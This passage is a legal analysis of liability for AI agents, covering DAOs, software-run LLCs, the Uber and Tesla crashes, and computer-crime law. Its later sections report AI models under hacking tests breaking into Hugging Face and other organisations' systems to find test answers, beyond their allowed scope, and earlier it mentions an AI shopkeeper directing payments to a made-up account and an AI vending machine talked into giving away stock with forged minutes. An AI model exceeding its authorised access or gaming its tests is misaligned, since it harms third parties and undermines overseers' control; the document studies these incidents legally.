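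Chhabria concluded that Lido could be a general partnership. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, whether or not they intend to be, and each can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. He let the case continue against three investment firms, including Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, that had allegedly helped run Lido. He dismissed a fourth because the complaint included too little about its involvement. He left open whether the partners were only the founders, everyone who had voted or everyone who held a token.

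This was an early ruling on facts that Chhabria had to assume were true. The case was still going in September 2025, when the court held that any right to move it to arbitration had lapsed, according to Duane Morris (2025). Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* notes that another California court had accepted that token holders in Ooki's predecessor could be partners.

These rulings could cover some AI agents. If two friends launch an AI agent to trade currencies and agree to split the profits, they have probably formed a partnership, and a victim could claim the whole loss from either of them. But an association needs at least two persons and a partnership needs co-owners, so an AI agent that held its own keys, with nobody voting or sharing the profits, would be neither.

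### Companies that software controls

Unlimited liability gives token holders a reason to supervise a DAO, but it also discourages them from joining one. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that founders register the DAO as a legal entity that protects its investors. Since 2021, Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs, which shields token holders much as it would the members of any other LLC. The Wyoming law originally allowed software to manage the company, but a 2022 amendment gave management to the members, either alone or together with the software, and required that the software be open to updates. The Marshall Islands' 2022 DAO law still lets a DAO choose to have software manage it.

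The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that ordinary American company law might already allow a company with no human members. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member. The LLC adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs how it is run, which requires it to do whatever a certain program decides. The person then resigns. The program is still not a legal person, but it controls one, and through the LLC it can own property, make contracts and sue.

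The difficult step is the resignation, because under the uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change, since the act does not list it among its fixed rules. If a court disagreed, he suggests, two LLCs could each become the other's only member.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied that courts would not read the statutes this way, because legislators wrote them for businesses with owners. Bayern has defended his reading, which fits the statutes' text. Scherer is probably right about how most judges would react to an LLC that nobody owns. But the dispute matters less than it seems, because a human can stay on as the sole member and never interfere. Gervais and Nay believe the law of several states already lets AI systems operate LLCs without continuous human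 oversight.

Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted that such companies were possible and warned in 2018 that they would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to arrest is an advantage. LoPucki did not expect legislators to stop them, because states and countries compete for company registrations and some place would always accept them. Most registries also do not record who controls a company.

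One reply to LoPucki's warning is that a criminal program can hold virtual currency without a company, and registering one would at least give investigators an address. But a company makes it easier to open a bank account, rent servers and hire people, so the warning applies best to fraud that has to look like a normal business.

AI systems have so far managed businesses only on a small scale and with human backing. In spring 2025, Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock and set the prices, sold some items at a loss and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Later that year, reporters at the Wall Street Journal tested a similar AI-run vending machine and talked it into giving away its stock, partly by using forged board minutes. Neither trial tested whether an AI system could be liable for a business,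 because existing companies owned the money and would have been responsible for any harm.

### How far the analogy holds

A company usually has some money, because its owners have invested in it and banks and suppliers want to see that it can pay. An AI agent has only the money somebody gives it. Chesterman (2026) raises the same objection to electronic persons in *From Slaves to Synths*. Putting the agent inside an LLC does not add any money.

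The analogy is weakest on deterrence. A fine affects a company's behaviour through people. Shareholders lose money, directors replace managers, and somebody like Pomeroy may be convicted as well. An AI agent has no savings or career to lose. A penalty can still work if a human owner profits from the agent and would bear the cost, but Bayern's company has no such owner.

AI agents may keep better records than companies. Pomeroy could make an agreement in conversation, whereas a well-designed AI agent can log every command it runs. But a log does not establish who is answerable for those commands. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) observes that current technical standards can show that an AI agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it, and proposes a register that ties every AI agent to an identified legal person. By contrast, in March 2025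 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a duty to report their real owners.

A government can also dissolve a company, which ends its business and distributes its remaining assets to its creditors and then its owners. Taking down Ooki DAO's website was roughly equivalent, but software on a blockchain can keep running without a website. Deleting an AI agent would be just as incomplete if somebody else had a copy, and it wouldn't compensate the victim.

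### A company with an AI agent and almost no money

Suppose Dana puts $2,000 into an LLC, gives it an AI agent and tells the agent to make money reselling concert tickets. The agent breaks into a ticket seller's system and causes $500,000 of damage. The ticket seller could sue the LLC and win, but would collect $2,000 at most. A prosecutor would have trouble convicting the LLC unless Dana knew about the break-in, and the LLC could not pay a large fine anyway.

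The ticket seller's best claim is probably against Dana for her own negligence. Limited liability protects her from the LLC's debts but not from liability for her own carelessness. If she gave the AI agent unrestricted internet access and never checked what it was doing, she could be personally liable, but the ticket seller would have to prove she was negligent.

It could also ask the court to pierce the corporate veil, that is, to make an owner pay the company's debts. American courts generally require proof that the owner treated the company as an extension of herself, for example by paying personal bills from its account, and that treating it as separate would lead to fraud or injustice. Having too little capital in the company helps the claimant's case, but courts disagree about how much weight to give it. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man had split a taxi fleet among ten companies,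 each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable to a pedestrian hit by one of the cabs. California's supreme court had been more willing to hold an owner liable in a 1961 case about a girl who drowned at a swimming pool whose operating company had no substantial assets. English courts are stricter than either. Since *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), they will pierce the veil only if someone uses a company to evade an existing legal obligation, and Dana had no obligation to the ticket seller when she formed her company.

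If Dana had used Bayern's method and resigned, the company would have no current owner for a court to reach by piercing the corporate veil. She would still be answerable for negligence in deploying the AI agent, and a court might find that she had remained in control. Creditors can also recover some payments that an owner took out of a company while it was insolvent. None of this helps the ticket seller if Dana has no money or nobody can find her, and the seller would then have to seek compensation from the developer.

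A bank lending to Dana's LLC could have demanded a personal guarantee, but the ticket seller never chose to deal with her and so had no chance to ask for one. Dana therefore has less reason to pay for monitoring than a deployer whose own money is at stake. Chesterman accepts that people might create companies for AI systems, but wants any limit on liability to be transparent and the operators to show in advance that they can pay for potential harm.

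## The Uber crash in Tempe: blaming the person nearest the machine

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in what Newsday (2023) calls the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car. The only person convicted was Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat. Unlike Dana's LLC, which could not pay for what its AI agent did, Uber had the money to pay, and it had engineers and managers for a prosecutor to question.

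### What the car detected and what Uber had switched off

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, was approaching at about 44 mph.

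- 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle.
- Over the next three seconds, the label switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", then became "bicycle". Each new label erased the record of her movement, so the software predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.
- At 1.5 seconds, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her.
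- At 1.2 seconds, it predicted a collision that it could no longer steer around. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, and the pause began.
- At 0.2 seconds, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gentle slowdown.
- At 0.02 seconds, Vasquez turned the wheel. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them. Uber had added the pause because false alarms might make the car brake violently. Even after the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether, not if it would just soften the impact.

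The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said their radars interfered with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's standard system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

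Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until autumn 2017, one employee watched the road while the other made notes. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars.

Vasquez spent about a third of the driving time looking down, once for 26 seconds straight. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to Newsday, her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was reading work messages on another phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

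The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. These findings did not settle who was legally at fault, because the NTSB does not decide that.

### The criminal case

Local prosecutors in Maricopa County passed the case to Yavapai County because they had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In a one-page letter, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She also recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Her letter came eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about Uber's safety culture.

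The case went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Safety campaigners objected that the prosecution left out her employer, the carmaker and whoever designed the road, according to Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020).

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 without going to trial, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that a crash was bound to happen once Uber put her in the car alone. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, explains that the conviction was for an "undesignated felony", which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

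The plea looks odd because, in Arizona, endangerment requires recklessness, while negligent homicide requires only criminal negligence. Vasquez therefore admitted to a more blameworthy state of mind but to a lesser crime, because endangerment doesn't require a death.

### Why prosecutors found mens rea in the driver

The case against Vasquez was simple. Uber had trained her to watch the road and banned phones in its cars, and a camera had recorded where she was looking. A jury could have decided from the video alone whether she had fallen far below the standard of a reasonable driver.

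Uber contributed through several decisions, probably made by different people, each for a technical or commercial reason. Arizona law generally holds a company criminally liable for a serious crime like homicide only if its directors or a senior manager took part in the criminal conduct, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. Prosecutors therefore could not simply attribute Vasquez's inattention to Uber, which could also point out that she had broken its rules.

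Still, the case against Uber was stronger than Polk's letter suggests. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, even though supervisors rarely checked the cameras. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. During the same period, it stopped sending a colleague along who might have noticed a driver looking at a phone. A senior manager who knew all this, and knew that the car would not brake hard in some emergencies, might have been consciously disregarding a substantial risk.

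A prosecutor would have had to find that manager. The people who supervised drivers may have known little about the braking software, and its engineers may not have heard about the phones. The dismissals also help Uber, since they show that it enforced its policy at least some of the time. A defence lawyer would have argued that Vasquez's choice to look away caused the death.

### The moral crumple zone

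The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the crash to illustrate a wider pattern before anyone had been charged. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human supervisor of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its designers.

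One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall. American headlines blamed the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so on paper only the pilots could have failed. In Tempe, the police chief told a reporter soon after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault, but that charges against the driver were possible.

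The prosecutor's remark about Vasquez's "one job" is a good reply to Elish. The Air France pilots were trying to save the plane while their instruments confused them, but Vasquez could have braked at any time, and Uber was paying her to be ready to do so. Her control was not especially limited until she had let the time to brake run out. When Elish wrote, it was less clear that Vasquez had not been looking at Uber's screen.

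But the NTSB cites consistent research showing that humans are poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse at it as the automation fails less often. Uber employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe, so it could be fairly sure that some would look away, even if it could not predict which ones.

Blaming Vasquez does not rule out blaming Uber, which probably deserved a good deal of the blame. Elish was writing about public perceptions rather than legal liability, but the outcome in Arizona fits her account fairly well. If prosecutors reliably charge the human supervisor, a company that relies on one instead of improving the machine has less to fear from criminal law.

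Uber made its test cars safer without having been charged. By December 2018 it had moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on, removed the one-second pause, put a second employee back in the car and installed a camera that alerted supervisors when a driver looked away. By then Arizona had suspended Uber's tests, and Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. The speed of these changes suggests that safer designs had been feasible before the crash, which would have helped the family if their case had gone to trial.

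### Benavides v. Tesla: dividing the fault

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer, and one in Miami did so in August 2025. George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary for law students, Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car.

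The claimants argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator. The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The rest of the compensation was McGee's share, and he had already settled with the claimants.

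A criminal court cannot assign a share of guilt, such as the 33%. It could convict both a driver and a company, but only if the prosecutor proved the whole offence against each.

Dividing fault does weaken the manufacturer's incentive to prevent crashes. If Tesla paid only its share of the compensation, a safety feature that prevented this crash would have saved it $43 million, although the harm was $129 million. Punitive damages can make up the difference, and here they were more than double it.

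Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), one of the group's lawyers argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The lawyer confuses how much each side contributed to the crash with how badly each behaved. A company responsible for a third of a crash can have behaved much worse than a driver who dropped a phone, though whether Tesla did is a fair question for the appeal.

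The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Electrek also reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the claimants did not exist. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime.

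Under the Act, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The company responsible for the car's driving, probably the manufacturer or the software developer, must show that it has the money and competence for that role.

The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person is immune from prosecution for how it drives, including speeding and dangerous driving. They must still insure the car and be fit to take over. If the car signals them to take over, it has to give them enough time, so an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact would not be enough. The immunity ends when that time runs out.

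If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds required information. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, rising to 14 if the offence is linked to a death or serious injury, and senior managers who consented to the offence can also be convicted. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and to avoid conviction the company must prove that it took reasonable precautions. This avoids much of the difficulty in the Uber case, because it is easier to prove that a test result is missing than that an engineer had a guilty mind.

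But the Act would not have protected Vasquez. Uber's car needed somebody to watch it, so the government could not have authorised it, and a British court would probably have treated her as the driver. McGee would have been in the same position, although the Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself unmonitored. The offence of withholding information applies only if a regulator asks for the information, and the NTSB criticised Arizona for having no safety-focused approval process for these tests. As of 2025, the UK government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

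### Could the Act be copied for AI agents?

Parliament could probably copy the scheme for narrow tasks. Suppose a developer sought authorisation for an AI agent that pays a company's invoices. A regulator could compare its work with a competent bookkeeper's, and the developer would answer for its mistakes. A general assistant like Andrew's would be much harder to authorise, because no test covers everything a person can do on a computer.

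For users of AI agents, the immunity should cover only how the agent carries out a lawful task. A user-in-charge mostly chooses a destination, which is rarely a crime, but an agent's user chooses a goal, which may itself be criminal, such as theft. Andrew would have had a decent claim to the immunity if the assistant had been authorised, since asking for a better place on a waiting list is lawful.

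An AI agent can hand control back to a human more easily than a car moving at 44 mph can, because it can stop before deleting something and wait until the next morning. But frequent requests for approval could put the user in Vasquez's position. Someone who has approved 200 harmless actions will probably approve the next one without reading it, and the developer could then blame the user. The law could discourage this by counting an approval only if the request clearly explained what the agent was about to do and whom it would affect. Otherwise, developers would have reason to add requests that protect them in court but prevent very little harm.

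Nobody can keep unauthorised software off the internet the way police can stop an unauthorised car. This may matter less than it seems, because businesses would have a reason to prefer authorised agents if using them gave them immunity. People who ran open-source agents would remain responsible for them under the ordinary rules.

The offence of withholding safety information would be the easiest part to copy, since it needs neither a driving test nor an immunity. If a developer found in testing that its agent sometimes deleted other people's records, and left this out of a required safety report, prosecutors could charge the developer without proving that anyone wanted the deletions. The law would also have to require developers to run specific tests, or they could avoid the offence by not testing for such problems.

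## The Hugging Face intrusion and Amazon v. Perplexity: computer crime without a human intruder

In the Uber case, prosecutors could at least charge the person in the driving seat. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told the models to do this. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations.

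A person who did this on purpose would very probably have committed a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against computer intrusion. Congress passed it in 1986 with human intruders in mind. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. But in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, one appeals court has ruled on who "accesses" a website when an AI agent does the clicking.

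### What the CFAA requires

The CFAA contains several offences, and three of them could matter here:

- Section 1030(a)(2): intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or going beyond one's authorization, and obtaining information.
- Section 1030(a)(5)(A): knowingly transmitting code or commands and thereby intentionally causing damage.
- Section 1030(a)(5)(B): intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causing damage.

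Under section 1030(g), the victim of a violation can also sue, usually by showing a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Most of these elements look easy to prove against whoever counts as the intruder at Hugging Face. OpenAI has said publicly that its models obtained information there, and Hugging Face had not given permission. The software developer Laurie Voss, who is not a lawyer, writes in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they* (2026) that Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace login secrets and hire outside investigators, which would easily cost more than $5,000. A defence lawyer might dispute how much of this was "damage", which the CFAA defines as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. The main difficulty is proving that the intruder acted "intentionally".

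### Whose intent counts

Some commentators have relied on the intent of the models, which were trying to get into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. Voss objects that this in effect treats a model as a person. The CFAA punishes "whoever" commits the offence, and in August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Perplexity's AI assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

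A prosecutor would therefore need a rule that attributes the models' aims to OpenAI. Such a rule exists for human employees. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to improve a test score, OpenAI would probably have been guilty under *New York Central*, even if it had forbidden the break-in. But the law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Voss cites, points out that models are not employees. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's models resemble the rough bouncer because they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, but by means it had forbidden, so OpenAI would probably have been liable if the law treated AI agents like employees.

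The doctrine of innocent agency does not help the prosecutor either, because somebody at OpenAI would still need to have intended the intrusion.

OpenAI's staff did intend the models to attack computers, but these were the practice targets in the test. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, so a man who shoots at his neighbour and kills a passer-by is guilty of murder. But he had criminal intent when he fired. Attacking your own practice targets is lawful, so OpenAI's staff had no criminal intent to transfer.

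In 1986 Congress raised the required mental state in the provisions on access from "knowingly" to "intentionally". A Senate committee explained that the conduct had to be the person's "conscious objective", which is close to purpose, the highest level in the Model Penal Code. California's computer-crime statute mostly requires knowing access, which is a little easier to prove. But OpenAI says it didn't know about the intrusion until Hugging Face told it days later.

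Voss found only one earlier case of a bot committing a crime. A Swiss art collective gave a program $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random items from illegal online markets, and in 2015 it bought ten ecstasy pills. The police held the program for three months, then dropped the case and returned everything except the drugs. The artists had a weaker excuse than OpenAI, because they could have expected random purchases from a drug market to include drugs.

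### Programs that did more damage than their makers intended

Cohen and colleagues rely on two cases in which a program caused harm that nobody wanted. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted to expose weak security and did not mean to harm the machines, but the program spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the government had to prove only that he intended to access the computers, and upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years' probation, community service and a fine of $10,050.

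In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a car owner claimed that a remote software update from Porsche had made his car's entertainment system restart repeatedly. Porsche did not mean to break anything, but a federal court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA because Porsche had deliberately accessed the car's system. The court ruled only on the complaint, so Porsche could still have won on the facts.

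Both cases help a prosecutor who can prove intentional access but not intentional damage. *Morris* also shows that a defendant need not choose each target, since Morris's program spread without further instructions. But Morris wrote it to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to reach its customers' cars, while OpenAI seems to have meant its models to stay inside the test. Neither decision covers the closer parallel of a student whose program was supposed to run only in his own laboratory but escaped through his own mistake.

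Intent could be easier to prove in a second intrusion of the same kind. Suppose a developer learns that its models entered outside computers in three of its last four tests, and runs a fifth without changing anything. Its lawyers could still argue that the intrusions were not its "conscious objective", but a jury might infer intent from the company's willingness to let them continue. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) similarly argues that the next organisation will find it harder to plead ignorance.

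### The recklessness theory

Cohen and colleagues find a plausible case under section 1030(a)(5)(B). OpenAI was testing highly capable models on a hacking task, with safeguards deliberately reduced, in an environment not completely cut off from the internet. A prosecutor could call that reckless disregard of a known risk.

In this section, however, recklessness applies only to the damage. The prosecutor must first prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorization. The section therefore covers a hacker who breaks into a hospital's network out of curiosity and carelessly crashes it. It does not seem to cover a company that carelessly lets an AI agent get into the hospital's network. As Voss puts it, "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone." Section 1030(a)(5)(A) doesn't require access, but it does require intentional damage, which would be even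 harder to prove here.

A civil claim under section 1030(g) has the same weakness, because the victim must show that the defendant violated the CFAA. The section also rules out claims for negligent software design. Hugging Face would probably do better suing for ordinary negligence under state law.

The evidence of recklessness would still matter in a negligence case. In May 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several other institutions published a paper on ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was using in July. According to Voss, an earlier OpenAI model succeeded 210 times in their trials, but only 120 counted because the other 90 exploited a different flaw from the one assigned. When the researchers turned OpenAI's usual safety filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt. OpenAI therefore knew that its models sometimes exploited unassigned flaws and that its filters could stop them, but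 it ran the July test with the filters reduced.

The first finding is only moderately strong evidence, since exploiting the wrong flaw in a practice target is very different from attacking another company. The second is also less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI would have learned little about what its models could do if it had left the filters on. Voss mentions an analogy others have drawn, that removing a car's brakes for a crash test does not make the crash a crime. The analogy is fair if the test track is closed, so a court would want to know how carefully OpenAI had checked that its test was isolated.

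The case against Anthropic looks weaker. Anthropic attributed its incidents to an error in setting up the tests, and it had told the models they had no internet access. If nobody noticed the error, Anthropic was at most negligent, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. Even a law that counted a model's own intent might not cover the incidents, since a person who thinks a target is simulated does not intend to break into a real company.

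### What a written risk decision does

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards before acting on it, including the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved it. They say this record can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. It could also be the prosecutor's best evidence, because it would help prove that the company was aware of the risk. To work as a defence, it would therefore have to show that the risk was small or worth taking.

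A jury would probably find the risk justified if a memo estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that the models would reach an outside computer, described an independent check of the isolation and explained why the test needed reduced safeguards. If the memo put the chance at 1 in 10 and a manager approved the test anyway to meet a release date, the memo would hurt the company's defense.

This gives a company some reason to write nothing down. Its managers could then say the risk never occurred to them, which is a defence to recklessness. But it is a poor defence to negligence, because a reasonable developer would have considered the risk, and the engineers' emails may show that somebody raised it. Legislators could remove this incentive by making the assessment compulsory, with penalties like those in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act.

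### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

British law would probably lead to much the same result. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, thinks the necessary intent was missing in the OpenAI case. It also thinks the law may not cover people who recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause harm.

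Section 1 is wider than the CFAA in one way, because it expressly does not require intent directed at any particular computer. If somebody had wanted the models to break into other people's systems, it would not matter that nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face.

The Act already punishes some recklessness. Section 3 covers a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and is reckless about whether it will impair the computer. "Doing an act" includes causing it to be done. But the person must know that the act is unauthorised, and a researcher who starts a test on the company's own machines normally believes that everything in it is authorised. Like the American statute, the Act can punish recklessness about the damage but not recklessness about the intrusion itself.

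### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Hugging Face had not authorized anyone to enter its production systems. Whether access is authorized is less clear when a customer sends an AI agent into their own account and the website objects. Amazon and Perplexity have been litigating that question since November 2025.

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. If a user asks it to find running shoes on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the user's browser communicates with Amazon throughout, and Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon directly. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity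 declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. She thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not Amazon's customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On this view, a user's permission to access a site does not extend to the user's AI agent. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data those agents had obtained.

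Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces Chesney's reasoning to *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that used its members' Facebook accounts, with their permission, to send messages to their friends. Facebook told the company to stop, but it carried on, and the Ninth Circuit held that this continued access was without authorization. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw him out despite the friend's permission.

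The injunction never took effect. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that two Ninth Circuit judges suspended it later in March. When a three-judge panel heard the appeal in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" according to a news report on Stockopedia.

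### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On 4 August 2026, the panel set the injunction aside without adopting Tung's suggestion. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the panel reasoned that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity was not accessing Amazon, in the panel's view, and the Assistant could not be the one doing so because it was not a person.

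The panel therefore did not decide whether an AI agent inherits its user's permission, since no one else needs permission if only the user is accessing the computer. *Power Ventures* remains good law, but the panel noted that the court in that case had focused on authorization and largely assumed access.

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It feared that Amazon's reading could make people criminals for using an AI browser. Treating users as the ones accessing Amazon protects them because they have permission to enter their own accounts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that using permitted access for an improper purpose does not violate the CFAA. A customer who sends an AI agent to buy shoes may be breaking Amazon's terms, but is probably not committing a crime.

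The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as a sensible reading of how the technology works. That reading is reasonable, though Perplexity's servers did more than an ordinary browser feature does, because they decided where the Assistant should click. If Perplexity's staff had chosen each click themselves, Tung's comparison with a borrowed key would look stronger. Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's post on his blog, commented that a software provider might become the legally relevant actor if it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line".

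The panel ruled only on access under the CFAA on these facts. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists questions the panel left open, including whether Amazon had lost $5,000 and whether a developer with more control over its AI agent could be the one who accesses a website. The panel also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September, so the case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit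 something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted its store directly, the dispute over access could reopen.

### What the ruling means for other AI agents

Perplexity benefited from having a user between itself and Amazon. OpenAI had no such user, because its staff were running its models in its own test. If an AI agent is only a tool, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the party that used it. The ruling may therefore make it easier to attribute the access at Hugging Face to OpenAI, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

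In the gym case, the same reasoning would point to Andrew, because OpenClaw ran on his device. He was allowed to use the booking system for his own classes, but cancelling another person's place would probably exceed his authorization. However, he seems not to have intended the cancellation.

Developers now have a reason to have their AI agents connect to other companies' websites from the user's device. This might protect developers under the CFAA without making anyone safer. If courts treat a developer's control over an agent as evidence that the developer accessed a website, developers will also have a reason to supervise their agents less, even where supervision would prevent harm. Courts could avoid this by distinguishing a developer that directs an agent to a website from one that only monitors the agent and can stop it.

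Websites can still use contracts and technical blocks. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, and showed users a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate its conditions of use. Amazon would not have to prove a guilty mind in a contract claim, but its contract is with its customers, and suing them would be bad for business.

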